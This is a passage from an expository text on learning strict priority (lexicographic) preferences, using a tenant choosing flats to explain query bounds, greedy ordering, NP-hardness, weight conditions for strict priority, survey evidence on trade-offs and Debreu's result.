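| Attributes | Chosen questions for the exact order, at most | Random comparisons for 5% prediction error, upper bound | Random comparisons for the exact order |
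|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 124 | 96 |
| 10 | 25 | 363 | 6,200 |
| 20 | 69 | 907 | 6.4 million |

Both columns for random comparisons use 95% confidence. A learner who knows the exact order makes no prediction errors, so prediction can't need more comparisons than identification. It seems to in the first row because the prediction bound has to hold for every possible source of pairs, which makes it too pessimistic for this one. By twenty attributes, identification needs far more random comparisons than prediction. Each extra attribute doubles the expected number of random comparisons before one separates the last two attributes, but adds only a few questions when the learner chooses them.

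Economists often use "identification" in a different sense, to mean that only one utility function, up to harmless rescaling, represents a given set of preferences. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that this is not enough to learn the function from finite data. A series of utility functions can fit more and more choices without approaching the true one. This problem does not arise with a finite number of flats, provided every pair has some chance of coming up. The learner will eventually find the order, but it may take too long to be useful to the tenant.

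### Good predictions from a wrong order

A learner can therefore predict well while being wrong about half of the person's priorities. Suppose it has the top five of ten attributes right and the bottom five in reverse order. With evenly split attributes, it gets only 1.3% of comparisons wrong. The order of the bottom five matters only when two flats agree on all of the top five, which happens once in 32 comparisons, and even then the reversed order often picks the right flat by luck.

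Wrong directions add more error, but still not much. If the learner has the bottom five attributes in the right order but all five directions wrong, so that it predicts the tenant prefers noise, for example, the error is 3.0%. Both models satisfy a 5% error guarantee.

The errors are much larger if the tenant filters the search to show only flats with all of the top five attributes. The learner with the reversed order then gets 41% of comparisons wrong, and the one with the wrong directions gets every pair of different flats wrong. It would be just as misleading to read the lower half of either model as a description of what the tenant cares about.

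If prediction is the only goal, the learner can save effort by ranking only the top few attributes. There are 967,680 ways to fill the top five of ten ranks with attributes and directions, compared with 3.7 billion complete orders. *Testable Testing* (2026) uses this kind of shortcut for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each check one attribute. With evenly split attributes and a target error of e, cutting a list off after about log₂(2/e) rules changes at most a share e/2 of its answers. For an error of 5%, the learner keeps five or six rules, however long the original list was. The number of random examples needed then grows with the logarithm of n rather than with n. A decision list classifies one item at a time instead of comparing two, but in a priority order, too, each attribute checked halves the share of cases still undecided.

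Few real attributes split evenly. Suppose 90% of flats have each of the ten attributes. Two flats then differ on any one attribute only 18% of the time, and the top five ranks decide 63% of comparisons, down from 97% with an even split. The learner therefore has to get more of the order right to predict well. But the lower ranks also decide more comparisons, which makes them easier to learn, and about one comparison in 300 shows which of the last two attributes ranks higher.

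Attributes that vary together cause a different problem. If every safe flat in the sample is also quiet and every unsafe one is noisy, no number of comparisons can show whether the tenant puts safety or quiet first. The learner can rank either one first without losing accuracy until an unsafe but quiet flat comes on the market.

### Records of what people chose

Many companies have only a list of what customers bought, with no comparisons. Fargier and colleagues designed their 2018 method for this kind of record. A letting agency could use it on a list of the flats its tenants rented, without knowing which flats they had turned down.

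The method assumes that all the alternatives have a hidden ranking and that people choose a higher-ranked alternative at least as often as a lower-ranked one. People can still miss the best alternative because there are too many to consider, an advertisement influenced them or it was unavailable. But the assumption is quite demanding for strict priorities. If safety comes first, tenants must choose the worst safe flat, 1000, at least as often as the best unsafe one, 0111.

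With yes/no attributes, the learner takes the more common value of each attribute as the preferred one, then ranks the attributes by how common those values are, from most to least common. If 90% of rented flats are safe, 75% quiet, 65% near and 55% cheap, the learned order is safe, quiet, near, cheap.

This works because of the assumption. If safe ranks above quiet, then 1011 ranks above 0111, 1010 above 0110, and so on for every pair of flats that match except that one is safe and the other is quiet. Tenants choose the safe flat in each pair at least as often as the quiet one. Flats with both attributes or neither affect both totals equally, so the share of chosen flats that are safe is at least as large as the share that are quiet.

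Fargier and colleagues also prove that, for yes/no attributes, this order gives the chosen alternatives the best possible average rank. With n attributes, the rank of a flat is

2ⁿ − (2ⁿ⁻¹x₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²x₂ + … + xₙ),

where xᵢ is 1 if the flat has the preferred value of the attribute at rank i, and 0 otherwise. The flat 1011 has rank 16 − (8 + 2 + 1) = 5. To find the average rank of all rented flats, we replace each xᵢ with the share of flats that have the preferred value, which gives 16 − (7.2 + 3.0 + 1.3 + 0.55) = 3.95. Because the first attribute carries the largest multiplier, the most common value should come first.

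### A loss that forgives mistakes at the bottom

Fargier and colleagues measure a mistake by how far it pushes people's choices down the list. Their *ranking loss* is

(average rank under the learned order − average rank under the true order) / number of alternatives,

where the average covers the alternatives in proportion to how often people choose them. A loss of zero is perfect, and a loss of 5% among 1,024 flats means that the flats people choose sit about 51 places too low on average.

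If the learner swaps the top two attributes in the example, the average rank rises from 3.95 to 4.55, a loss of 3.8%. Swapping the last two raises it only to 4.05, a loss of 0.6%. In general, the loss from swapping ranks k and k + 1 is the difference between their shares multiplied by 2^−(k+1). For the last two of ten attributes, the multiplier is 1/1,024, so even a large difference in shares causes a loss below 0.1%. That swap moves any flat by at most one place.

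The loss also gives little weight to mistakes among the flats that people rarely choose. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) argue in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* that this is acceptable in practice because records of past choices contain little information about such alternatives.

The loss from a wrong order is also smallest when the order is hardest to learn. In the example, the shares of near and cheap flats differ by ten percentage points. If about half of all rented flats have just one of these two attributes, around 130 records give a 95% chance of ranking the attributes correctly. If the shares differed by one point, this would take more than 13,000 records, but the loss would be a tenth as large. If the shares were equal, which the assumption allows, no number of records would settle the order, and the loss would be zero.

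A low ranking loss is therefore a poor guide to what people value, because the learner may still have the bottom half of the order wrong, just as it may when prediction error is low.

### How many records are enough

The 2022 paper proves that the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. For a single priority order with yes/no attributes, the end of the proof gives

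m ≥ 18 × (ln 2 + ln(n + 1) + ln(1/d)) / e²,

where e is now the permitted ranking loss. With ten attributes and both allowances at 5%, this comes to about 43,800 records. A hundred attributes would take about 59,800, only 36% more.

The number of records needed grows slowly with the number of attributes because every record contains information about every attribute. One rented flat adds to the counts for safe, quiet, near and cheap at once, and the learner only needs a good estimate of each share. With more attributes, at least one estimate is more likely to be badly off, but a modest number of extra records makes up for that.

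The factor of 18 is much larger than necessary for yes/no attributes. The multipliers in the rank formula halve at each step, so an order's average rank, as a fraction of the list, is off by at most the largest error in any share. Estimating every share to within e/2 is therefore enough. By the standard inequality the paper uses, this takes 2 ln(2n/d)/e² records, or about 4,800 for ten attributes and 6,600 for a hundred.

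Halving the permitted loss requires four times as many records of past choices, whereas halving the prediction error requires only twice as many comparisons. This is because a correct answer to a comparison rules out every order that disagrees with it, while any tenant may have settled for a less than ideal flat, so the learner cannot rule out an order from a single rental and has to average over many.

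### When the counts mislead

The theory does not account for which alternatives were on offer, which may matter more in practice than the number of records. Fargier and colleagues had online configurators in mind, where a customer builds a product, such as a car, by picking options. Tenants have to choose from the flats available. Suppose only one flat in five is quiet, and tenants are twice as likely to take a quiet flat as a noisy one. Two thirds of the rented flats will still be noisy, so the learner will infer that tenants prefer noise. An agency could correct for this if it also kept a list of its vacant flats, but the method does not use such a list.

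Another difficulty is that the records usually come from many people. Hardly anyone buys enough cars or rents enough flats for a learner to estimate that person's priorities from their choices alone. The 2018 study therefore sorted past sales into clusters of similar products and learned a separate model for each cluster, assuming that people who buy similar things have similar preferences. Each model describes a typical customer in its cluster and may not match any individual's order of priorities.

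The study tested this on 27,088 sales of one type of Renault car, described by 48 attributes, most of them yes/no. For each sale held back for testing, the program went through the attributes in random order and recommended a value for each, given the buyer's actual choices for the earlier attributes. Between 78% and 88% of the recommendations matched the buyer's choice, depending on the number of clusters and the type of model. Accuracy was highest with three clusters and dropped with five, which left fewer sales in each cluster to learn from.

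These results are encouraging for recommendation but are weaker evidence about fixed priority orders. The models could change the order of attributes depending on earlier choices, and the most accurate ones could also treat up to three attributes as a single unit. The percentages also include easy cases. If nine out of ten buyers choose the same option, a program that always recommends it will be right 90% of the time without any information about priorities.

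## Computing an order that fits the answers

A learner has to turn a list of past comparisons into a priority order. With four attributes it can try all 24 orders, but twenty attributes have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A simple method finds an order that fits every answer almost immediately, if one exists. Otherwise, finding the order that violates the fewest answers gets very slow as the number of attributes grows, though a computer can still do it for about twenty.

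### Ranking one attribute at a time

The learner builds the order from the top down. An answer *contradicts* an attribute if the flat the tenant turned down has the better value on it. The learner picks any attribute that no answer contradicts and ranks it first. This attribute decides every comparison in which the flats differ on it, so the learner drops those answers and repeats the step with the rest. Computer scientists call this method greedy because the learner takes whatever looks best at each step and never goes back. Booth and colleagues credit Dombi, Imreh and Vincze with showing that the method works for priority orders.

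Suppose the learner knows the preferred directions and the tenant has given four answers.

| Answer | Picked | Turned down | Picked flat is better on | Other flat is better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1010 | 0101 | safe, near | quiet, cheap |
| B | 1100 | 0110 | safe | near |
| C | 1110 | 1101 | near | cheap |
| D | 0110 | 0011 | quiet | cheap |

Answer A contradicts quiet, B contradicts near, and A, C and D all contradict cheap. No answer contradicts safe, so it comes first and decides A and B. Neither C nor D contradicts quiet or near, so the learner may rank either quiet or near second. Choosing quiet gives the order safe, quiet, near, cheap, and choosing near gives safe, near, quiet, cheap. Both orders fit all four answers. They disagree on 8 of the 120 pairs of flats, such as 1100 and 1010, and one question about any of these pairs would decide between the two orders.

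Neither choice can leave the learner with no attribute to choose later if a perfect order exists, meaning one that fits every answer. The learner can always choose the highest unranked attribute in the perfect order, because no remaining answer contradicts it. In every remaining answer, the flats agree on all the attributes ranked so far, which include everything above this attribute in the perfect order. If the flats differ on this attribute, it therefore decides the answer and must favour the flat that the tenant picked. If the learner gets stuck, no priority order fits, and the tenant either made a mistake or does not have strict priorities.

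With 20 attributes and 500 answers, the whole procedure takes at most about 100,000 simple checks.

The method also works when the directions are unknown. An attribute can then come next if the remaining answers all favour the same direction whenever the flats differ on it, and the learner adopts that direction. The tenant picked the more expensive flat in A, C and D, so the learner may reach the odd conclusion that the tenant's top priority is a high rent. Of the 384 possible combinations of order and directions, 40 fit the four answers, and 24 of these put high rent first. Any obvious direction is therefore worth fixing before starting.

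Some people may give two attributes equal priority. *Learning Importance of Preferences* (Zhu and Truszczynski, 2016) allows several attributes to share a rank. A person cannot choose between two flats if attributes of equal rank favour different flats and no higher-ranked attribute separates them. A tenant who can't decide between 1000 and 0100 therefore ranks safe and quiet equally. The paper's algorithm finds the attributes that cannot be in the top rank. If a tenant picks 1000 over 0100, quiet cannot be in the top rank. If the tenant also can't decide between 0100 and 0010, near cannot be in the top rank either, because without quiet to oppose it, near would make the tenant pick 0010. The algorithm finds a ranking that fits all the answers whenever one exists, and it uses as few ranks as possible.

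### One answer that does not fit

Suppose the tenant with strict ranks gives a fifth answer, E, picking 0001 over 1000. This answer counts against safe, so every attribute now has at least one answer against it, and the method stops before ranking anything. Booth and colleagues admit that their version, which stops in this way, is quite sensitive to errors.

Schmitt and Martignon, and Kohli and Jedidi, let the learner continue by ranking next the attribute that the fewest remaining answers contradict. Here safe, quiet and near tie, with one contradicting answer each. If the learner picks safe, it can complete the order violating only answer E. If it picks quiet, it violates answer A and is left with answers that rank safe above near, near above cheap and cheap above safe. No order fits all three, so it has to violate a second answer, one more than it needed to.

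Three orders violate just one of the five answers. Two of them put safe first and violate E. The third, which is near, quiet, cheap, safe, puts safe last and violates B. We therefore can't tell which answer was the mistake by finding the fewest violations, and we would need more comparisons to learn whether safety is this tenant's highest or lowest priority.

A mistake can also go unnoticed. If the tenant had given only the first four answers and clicked on the wrong flat in B, three orders would fit all four answers, each with "near" at the top.

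### Why the best fit is hard to find

Schmitt and Martignon prove that finding the order with the fewest violations is *NP-complete* when posed as a yes/no question: is there an order that violates at most k answers? A fast method for any NP-complete problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which researchers have sought them for decades without success. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

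The proof translates a problem about networks into one about priorities. Given some points joined by lines, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Five answers about flats are enough to show the translation:

- The tenant picks 0111, 1011 and 1101 over 1110, so cheap ranks above safe, quiet and near.
- The tenant picks 1110 over 0011, so safe or quiet ranks above cheap.
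- The tenant picks 1110 over 1001, so quiet or near ranks above cheap.

The points of the network are safe, quiet and near, and the last two answers are its lines, one joining safe to quiet and the other joining quiet to near. Each attribute ranked above cheap violates one of the first three answers. To satisfy the last two, the learner has to rank at least one end of each line above cheap. The best order puts only quiet above cheap, which violates one answer. For answers built this way from any network, the fewest violations equals the fewest points needed to touch every line, so a fast way to find the best order would also solve the network problem quickly.

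A tenant who gives safe, quiet and near a weight of 3 each and cheap a weight of 4 would give exactly the five answers in this example, and the same weights work for any network. The problem is therefore hard even when the person makes trade-offs consistently and answers without mistakes.

Finding an order that is nearly as good as the best one is also hard. Using a similar translation, Schmitt and Martignon show that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to stay within a constant multiple of the fewest violations, however large the constant. The guarantee for learning from random comparisons when a tenant answers correctly relied on finding an order that fits every answer. When no order does, the learner needs one that is close to the best available, and they conclude that, under a similar assumption, no fast method can always find it.

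If every flat has exactly one advantage, as in 1000 against 0100, each answer ranks one attribute above another. The learner can then sort the attributes quickly unless the answers form a cycle, in which case the problem is again NP-complete.

A learner can still find the best order exactly when there are few attributes, because hardness results describe what happens as problems grow. The number of answers an attribute violates depends on which attributes rank above it, but not on their order. The learner can therefore work out the fewest violations for each possible set of top attributes, starting with single attributes and adding one at a time. For twenty attributes, this technique, called dynamic programming, considers about a million sets and ten million ways of extending them, instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. An ordinary computer can manage this, but each further attribute roughly doubles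 the work, so the technique is impractical for fifty attributes.

### How far off the greedy method can be

For longer lists the learner may have to use the greedy method, which has a weaker guarantee. Schmitt and Martignon prove that its order violates at most n times as many answers as the best order, where n is the number of attributes. The top attribute of the best order violates no more answers than the whole order does, and the learner picks an attribute that violates no more than this. Dropping answers cannot increase the number that the best order violates, so the same limit applies at each of the n steps. If a perfect order exists, the limit is zero, so the greedy method finds one.

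The guarantee cannot be much better than this, because Schmitt and Martignon also construct cases in which the greedy method violates n/2 times as many answers as necessary. Their construction with four attributes is equivalent to a tenant picking 0000 over 0001, 1000 over 1001, and 0001 over both 0100 and 0010. The best order puts cheap first and gets two answers wrong. The greedy method starts with safe, which no answer contradicts because the two flats in each pair never differ on it. It then ranks quiet and near, with one contradiction each, above cheap, which has two. With cheap last, the order gets all four answers wrong. With ten attributes, the same pattern gives ten wrong answers, while the best order gives two.

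No order could satisfy the two answers that count against cheap in this example, because the tenant picked a flat that was worse on price and better on nothing. Removing such answers before starting would avoid the trap here.

It is easier to guarantee that a share of the answers will be correct. If the learner can choose the directions, it can leave the attributes in any order and give each one the direction that most of the remaining answers support. Schmitt and Martignon show that this gets at least half of the answers right, though tossing a coin would also get half right on average.

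An even simpler approach is to score each attribute separately. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed this in *take-the-best*, a model of how people make quick judgements. An attribute's score is its success rate, which is how often it favours the picked flat when the two flats differ on it. The attributes are then ranked from the highest rate to the lowest. This method can fail to find an order that fits every answer even when one exists, as Schmitt and Martignon show with an example that translates into four answers about flats.

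| Picked | Turned down | Safe | Quiet | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0010 | same | right | wrong |
| 1000 | 0100 | right | wrong | same |
| 1010 | 0100 | right | wrong | right |
| 1110 | 1000 | same | right | right |
| Success rate | | 100% | 50% | 67% |

Take-the-best ranks safe first, near second and quiet third, which gets the first answer wrong. The order safe, quiet, near gets all four right. Quiet scores badly only because of the second and third answers, which safe has already decided. On the other two, quiet is right both times and near only once. The greedy method finds this order because it drops the decided answers and recounts after every step, while take-the-best counts only once, at the start.

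### When many orders fit

Many orders usually fit a small number of answers. Answers A and B alone show that safe comes first but don't determine the order of the other three attributes, so six orders fit. The greedy method returns one of the six arbitrarily.

One alternative is to keep all six orders and predict each new comparison by majority vote. For example, 1100 beats 1011 only if quiet outranks both near and cheap. This is true in two of the six orders, so the vote goes to 1011 by four to two. If all six are equally likely to be the tenant's order, no other method is right more often on average. The gain is small in this case, since voting gets 8 of the 120 pairs wrong on average, compared with 8.7 for a single fitting order.

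With many attributes, the learner cannot list every order that fits. It can sample them by running the greedy method repeatedly and choosing at random whenever several attributes are available, but some orders will come up more often than others.

A single inconsistent answer can rule out every order. The learner can then give every order a vote and reduce its weight for each answer it violates, as in the search with noisy answers. Suppose each of the five answers A to E has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand. Safe then has a 55% chance of being the top priority, near 35%, quiet 9% and cheap 1%. These probabilities describe the tenant better than any single order with one violation, because some of those orders put safe first and others put it last.

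A more cautious learner may make no prediction when the fitting orders disagree. Wilson (2014), in *Preference Inference Based on Lexicographic Models*, draws only the conclusions that hold in all of those orders. After answers A and B, the learner can predict 102 of the 120 pairs, though 65 of these contain no conflict and could be predicted before any answers. After answers A to D, it can predict 112.

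The learner can do this without listing the orders. To check whether the tenant must prefer 1010 to 1001, it tries to build a fitting order that prefers 1001. At each step it looks for an attribute that favours 1001 and that no remaining answer contradicts. If it finds one, ranking it next gives a counterexample, so the learner makes no prediction. Otherwise it ranks any uncontradicted attribute on which the two flats agree, and continues. With answers A to D, it can rank safe and then quiet, on which the flats agree. The attempt then fails, because C still contradicts cheap, the only attribute that favours 1001, and near favours 1010. The tenant must therefore prefer 1010.

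The learner never has to backtrack here either. Ranking another attribute can only reduce the number of remaining answers, so an attribute that is available now will stay available.

Wilson's example shows how much these conclusions depend on assuming strict priority. A user prefers a luxury hotel in the city centre without a pool to a medium-quality hotel outside the centre with one. The user also prefers a medium hotel in the centre to a luxury one outside it when both have pools. The system assumes that a pool is never a drawback. Quality cannot come first, because the user chooses the luxury hotel once and the medium hotel once. A pool cannot come first either, because the user's first choice is the hotel without one. Location must therefore come first, so a medium hotel in the centre without a pool must beat a luxury hotel outside it with one. But if the user gives luxury a weight of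 2, the centre 3 and a pool 4, both choices still fit and the conclusion is false, because the medium hotel scores 3 and the luxury hotel scores 6.

Wilson calls this kind of inference adventurous and suggests using it when the system knows little about the user and needs some reason to show certain options first. Before relying on it, the learner should check that at least one order fits the answers. No order fits answers A to E, so the procedure would find no counterexample to any claim and would confirm both that the tenant prefers 1000 to 0111 and the reverse.

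### How well the greedy method copes with errors

A worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to typical performance, which Kohli and Jedidi measured in a simulation with five types of artificial customer. One type had a strict priority order over attributes, and another used trade-off weights. The other three followed variants of strict priority: one was indifferent between certain values of an attribute, one ranked individual values instead of whole attributes, and one did both.

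Each customer judged products with either five or eight attributes. The five-attribute products had two attributes with four possible values, two with three and one with two. The eight-attribute products had three more attributes with two values each. The customer ranked either 24 or 32 products, which gave 276 or 496 comparisons, and the program then reversed a random 5% or 20% of them. There were 40 combinations of settings in all. Kohli and Jedidi ran each one 20 times with a new set of priorities or weights, and fitted all five models each time so they could also compare the fits.

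They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well the greedy method recovered the order of attributes. Tau is the share of attribute pairs that the learner puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect match and guessing averages 0. For customers with a strict priority order, the average values of tau were as follows.

| Attributes | Products | Comparisons | Tau, 5% reversed | Tau, 20% reversed |
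|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 276 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 24 | 276 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 32 | 496 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The method took less than a second each time. At the lower error rate, it came close to the true order in every setting, much better than the worst case the theory allows. The weakest result, 0.63, means that about 5 of the 28 pairs of attributes were in the wrong order. Each setting had only 20 runs, so smaller differences, such as the slightly lower values for five attributes when there were more products, may be due to chance.

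The most likely reason for the weak results with eight attributes and 24 products is again that few comparisons test the lower ranks. There may be no two products among the 24 that match on the top six attributes, in which case the learner has to guess the order of the last two.

Real people may be harder to learn from than these customers, because the program reversed answers independently and at random, while people may repeat the same mistake. However, tau counts a swap at the bottom of the order as heavily as one at the top, so an order with a tau of 0.63 can still predict well.

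## Telling strict priority from trade-offs

The halving search and the greedy method both return a priority order even for a person who makes trade-offs. To check whether the person strictly follows that order, the learner has to ask about the few pairs on which strict priority and trade-offs can give different answers. With four attributes, three well-chosen questions are enough to detect trade-offs, unless the person's weights give exactly the same answers as a strict order. Because no number of questions can rule out such weights, the learner can't prove that a person never makes trade-offs.

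### When weights act like a strict order

Kohli and Jedidi work out which weights do this. Number the attributes from most to least important, and let an alternative's total be w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where xₖ is its value on attribute k and wₖ is the weight. These totals rank all the alternatives by strict priority if and only if, for every attribute k,

wₖ × (smallest step on k) > the sum of wⱼ × (full range of j) over all lower attributes j.

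An attribute's smallest step is the smallest gap between two neighbouring values, and its full range is the gap between its best and worst values. The smallest advantage on an attribute must outweigh the largest disadvantages on all lower-ranked attributes combined.

The condition is sufficient. Suppose two alternatives first differ on attribute k. The one that is better on k gains at least the left-hand side of the inequality there and loses at most the right-hand side on the attributes below, so it has the higher total. The condition is also necessary. Suppose it fails for some k, and two alternatives match on every attribute above k. The first is better on k by the smallest step but has the worst value on every attribute below, while the second has the best. Strict priority picks the first, but its total is no higher than the second's.

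For yes/no attributes, every step and every range is 1, so strict priority requires each weight to exceed the sum of the weights below it. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, since 8 > 7, 4 > 3 and 2 > 1. The weights 10, 6, 3 and 2 meet it for quiet and near but not for safe, because 10 is less than 11. The weights 7, 6, 5 and 3 fail it for both safe and quiet. If the weights decrease in the order safe, quiet, near, cheap and no two flats tie, they can produce 14 rankings of the sixteen flats, only one of which is strict.

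Strict priority requires steeper weights when attributes have more values. Kohli and Jedidi give the example of clock time. An hour counts for 3,600 seconds, one more than 59 minutes and 59 seconds, so hours always take priority over minutes, and minutes over seconds. Uneven steps between values require even steeper weights. In another of their examples, three attributes can each be 0, 10 or 99, so the smallest step is 10 and the range is 99. If the lowest attribute has a weight of 1, the middle one needs a weight above 9.9. If the middle weight is 10, the top one must be above 108.9.

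### What the answers can prove

The weights 8, 4, 2, 1 and the weights 1000, 100, 10, 1 rank the flats identically, so we can't conclude from the first set that safety matters twice as much as quiet. Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading such weights this way.

A tenant who weights advantages by 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adds them up answers all 120 questions the same way as a tenant with strict priorities. Such weights exist whenever there are finitely many attributes with finitely many values, so no set of answers about such alternatives can prove that a person has strict priorities.

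The two tenants may still choose differently when a new attribute is added. Suppose some flats have a balcony, and the first tenant gives it a weight of 3. An unsafe flat with the other four advantages now scores 10, so the first tenant prefers it to a flat that is only safe, which scores 8. The tenant with strict priorities still takes the safe one. A finding of strict priority therefore holds only for the attributes and values covered by the questions.

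Refuting strict priority is much easier. If the tenant answers correctly, picking 0111 over 1000 rules out every order with safe on top. Ruling out all orders takes at least three answers from a person with consistent weights. The tenant with weights of 7, 6, 5 and 3 does this by picking 1000 over 0100, 1000 over 0010, and 0110 over 1000. Safety outweighs quiet and near separately but not together. Two answers can rule out every order only if each advantage of the flat picked in either answer is a disadvantage of the flat picked in the other. No weights fit two such answers.

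### A test with n − 1 questions

The weight condition gives a direct test of a proposed order. For each attribute, the learner asks whether the person prefers an option with only that attribute to an option with all the lower-ranked ones. The last attribute has nothing below it, so n attributes need n − 1 questions. The order safe, quiet, near, cheap needs three.

| Question | Strict order | Weights 10, 6, 3, 2 | Weights 7, 6, 5, 3 |
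|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 or 0111 | 1000 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 0100 or 0011 | 0100 | 0100 | 0011 |
| 0010 or 0001 | 0010 | 0010 | 0010 |

A tenant who picks the first flat all three times will agree with the order on all 120 pairs. Any safe flat is at least as good as 1000, and any unsafe flat is no better than 0111, so the first answer settles the 64 pairs in which only one flat is safe. Likewise, the second answer settles 32 pairs and the third settles 16. The remaining 8 pairs differ only on price, and the preferred direction on price is already known.

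The learner must ask all three questions. For example, a tenant with weights of 20, 6, 4 and 3 fails only the second.

The test assumes that the tenant judges attributes independently. The second question is about two unsafe flats, and its answer applies to safe flats only if safety does not affect how the tenant weighs quiet against near and cheap. Without this assumption, the learner has to ask the second question for both safe and unsafe flats, and the third for all four combinations of safe and quiet. This raises the number of questions from three to seven for four attributes, and from nine to 511 for ten.

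Comparing each attribute with the next one in the order, such as 1000 against 0100, also takes n − 1 questions, but it is a weaker test. The tenant with weights of 10, 6, 3 and 2 passes every comparison because each weight is larger than the next.

In the earlier four-question halving search, this tenant would also give the same answers as one with strict priorities. The last two questions already test quiet against near and cheap together, and near against cheap. The learner therefore needs only one more question, a choice between 1000 and 0111, to tell the two tenants apart.

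If the tenant picks 0111, the learner still has to find out whether the order was wrong or the tenant is making a trade-off. It is a trade-off if the tenant prefers safe to each of the other attributes when they are compared one at a time.

Wrong answers are a serious problem for such a short test. If 5% of answers are wrong, 14% of tenants with strict priorities will fail at least one of the three questions, and 37% will fail at least one of the nine questions needed for ten attributes. The learner can check the second and third answers by asking again with different flats. But the question that tests safety against all the other attributes can only be repeated exactly, because only one pair of flats differs on every attribute in the right way. A mistake is less harmful when the tenant finds the pair hard to judge because the totals are nearly equal. With weights of 10, 6, 3 and 2, such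 a mistake affects the prediction for only one pair in 120.

People may also find the flats in these questions unrealistic. With ten attributes, the first question compares a flat whose only merit is safety with a flat that has every merit except safety. A tenant might suspect that the second flat has a hidden flaw, or say "safety first" on principle without imagining living in the first flat. The learner could instead ask about less extreme pairs that come up on the market. It would then learn only whether strict priority describes the tenant's choices in that market, though this may be all it needs.

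### How the range changes the result

A person who makes trade-offs can appear to have strict priorities if the alternatives do not differ enough. Suppose each step on attribute A is worth 10 points to the person and each unit of attribute B is worth 1. If B ranges from 0 to 5, an advantage of one step on A always decides the choice, so A looks strictly prior. The trade-off can show up if B ranges from 0 to 20, because an advantage of more than 10 units on B then outweighs one step on A.

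In the flat example, A could be safety and each unit of B could be €10 off the monthly rent. If rents differ by at most €50, this tenant always takes the safe flat. If they differ by up to €200, the same preferences lead the tenant to take an unsafe flat when it is more than €100 cheaper.

Even with the wider range, a learner who picks pairs at random may miss the trade-off. If rents are whole numbers of units from 0 to 20, there are 441 ways to pair a safe flat with an unsafe one, and the tenant prefers the unsafe flat in only 55 of them.

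Yes/no attributes can hide the problem, because "cheap" might mean €50 less rent or €200 less. Before the test, the learner should decide what each word means and tell the tenant. The range of values can also affect the apparent order of priorities. Kohli and Jedidi suggest that if a survey included absurdly high prices, customers might reject those first, then consider other attributes, and return to price later.

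Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) examined this problem in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, using three surveys in which Norwegian travellers chose between pairs of trips. Most attributes were set at the value for the respondent's usual trip, 25% below it or 25% above it. For someone whose usual trip takes 20 minutes and costs €2, the times would be 15, 20 and 25 minutes and the prices €1.50, €2.00 and €2.50. Any two different times are at least five minutes apart, and the prices are at most €1 apart. If only time and price matter, anyone willing to pay more than €1 to save five minutes, or €12 an hour, will always take the faster trip.

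Between 21% and 41% of respondents, depending on the survey and the series of questions, always chose the trip that was best on one particular attribute. Killi and colleagues conclude that the main reason was strong but ordinary trade-offs combined with ranges of attribute values that were too narrow. Car commuters with higher incomes were more likely to always take the fastest trip, and respondents with lower incomes in the Oslo public transport survey were more likely to always take the cheapest, as we would expect if people weigh time against money.

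In one series of questions in the car survey, time and price varied by only 10% either way, less than in the other two series. The narrower ranges shrink both sides of the weight condition equally, so they should make no difference for these two attributes. The share who always took the fastest trip was similar, at 17% compared with 19% and 22% in the other series, though the third attribute also changed.

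The evidence for trade-offs is indirect because income could also affect which attribute a person puts first. Killi and colleagues point out that giving different groups different ranges would have allowed a more direct test.

Another option is to widen the range for each person based on their answers. Cairns, van der Pol and Lloyd (2002), in *Decision making heuristics and the elicitation of preferences*, considered whether people may appear not to make trade-offs because the survey never offers them an acceptable one. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, therefore varied the trade-offs systematically based on each person's previous answer.

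With flats, the learner could offer an unsafe flat at a discount of €50 a month and double the discount each time the tenant refuses. The fifth offer would be a discount of €800. If the tenant accepts any of these offers, safety does not have strict priority over rent. If the tenant would refuse an unsafe flat that normally costs €900 a month even when it is free, safety may have strict priority or may be worth more than €900 a month to them, and changing the rent alone cannot show which.

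Killi and colleagues warn that widening the range may also make the choices harder, so that people answer less consistently or simplify the task by looking at only one attribute. Simplifying in this way would produce the same pattern that the learner is trying to explain.

### Continuous attributes and Debreu's result

The learner can also test strict priority by shrinking the advantage on the top attribute. If safety is rated on a fine scale instead of as a yes or no, a tenant who gives it strict priority must give up quiet, near and cheap together for even the smallest improvement in the rating. A tenant with ordinary weights will refuse once the improvement is small enough.

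If the rating can take any value in an interval, it has no smallest step, so no weight is large enough to satisfy Kohli and Jedidi's condition. Debreu showed that no numerical score, or utility function, can represent strict priority in this case, whether or not it adds up weights.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a score did exist, and consider only flats that are quiet or noisy and have some safety rating.

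1. At each safety rating, the quiet flat scores higher than the noisy one, which leaves a gap between the two scores.
2. At any higher rating, even the noisy flat scores above the quiet flat at the lower rating. The gaps for different ratings therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so each rating has a fraction of its own.
4. Mathematicians can put all fractions into a single numbered list but cannot do the same for all the values in an interval. There are therefore too few fractions, and the score cannot exist.

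The difficulty comes from ranking a continuous attribute above another one. Kohli and Jedidi note that a score exists when the more important of two attributes takes whole numbers and only the other is continuous. If a tenant puts the number of bedrooms first and sunlight second, with sunlight measured from 0 up to but not including 1, a two-bedroom flat with sunlight of 0.7 scores 2.7.

Kohli and Jedidi argue that little is lost in practice by assuming a finite number of values, since prices have a smallest unit and nobody can measure distance perfectly. But the finer the scale, the less plausible it is that ordinary weights could reproduce a strict order. If quiet, near and cheap have weights of 4, 2 and 1, each step in safety must count for more than their sum, 7, for safety to take strict priority. With ten steps, the best safety rating is worth over 70 points more than the worst, and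 with a thousand steps, over 7,000.

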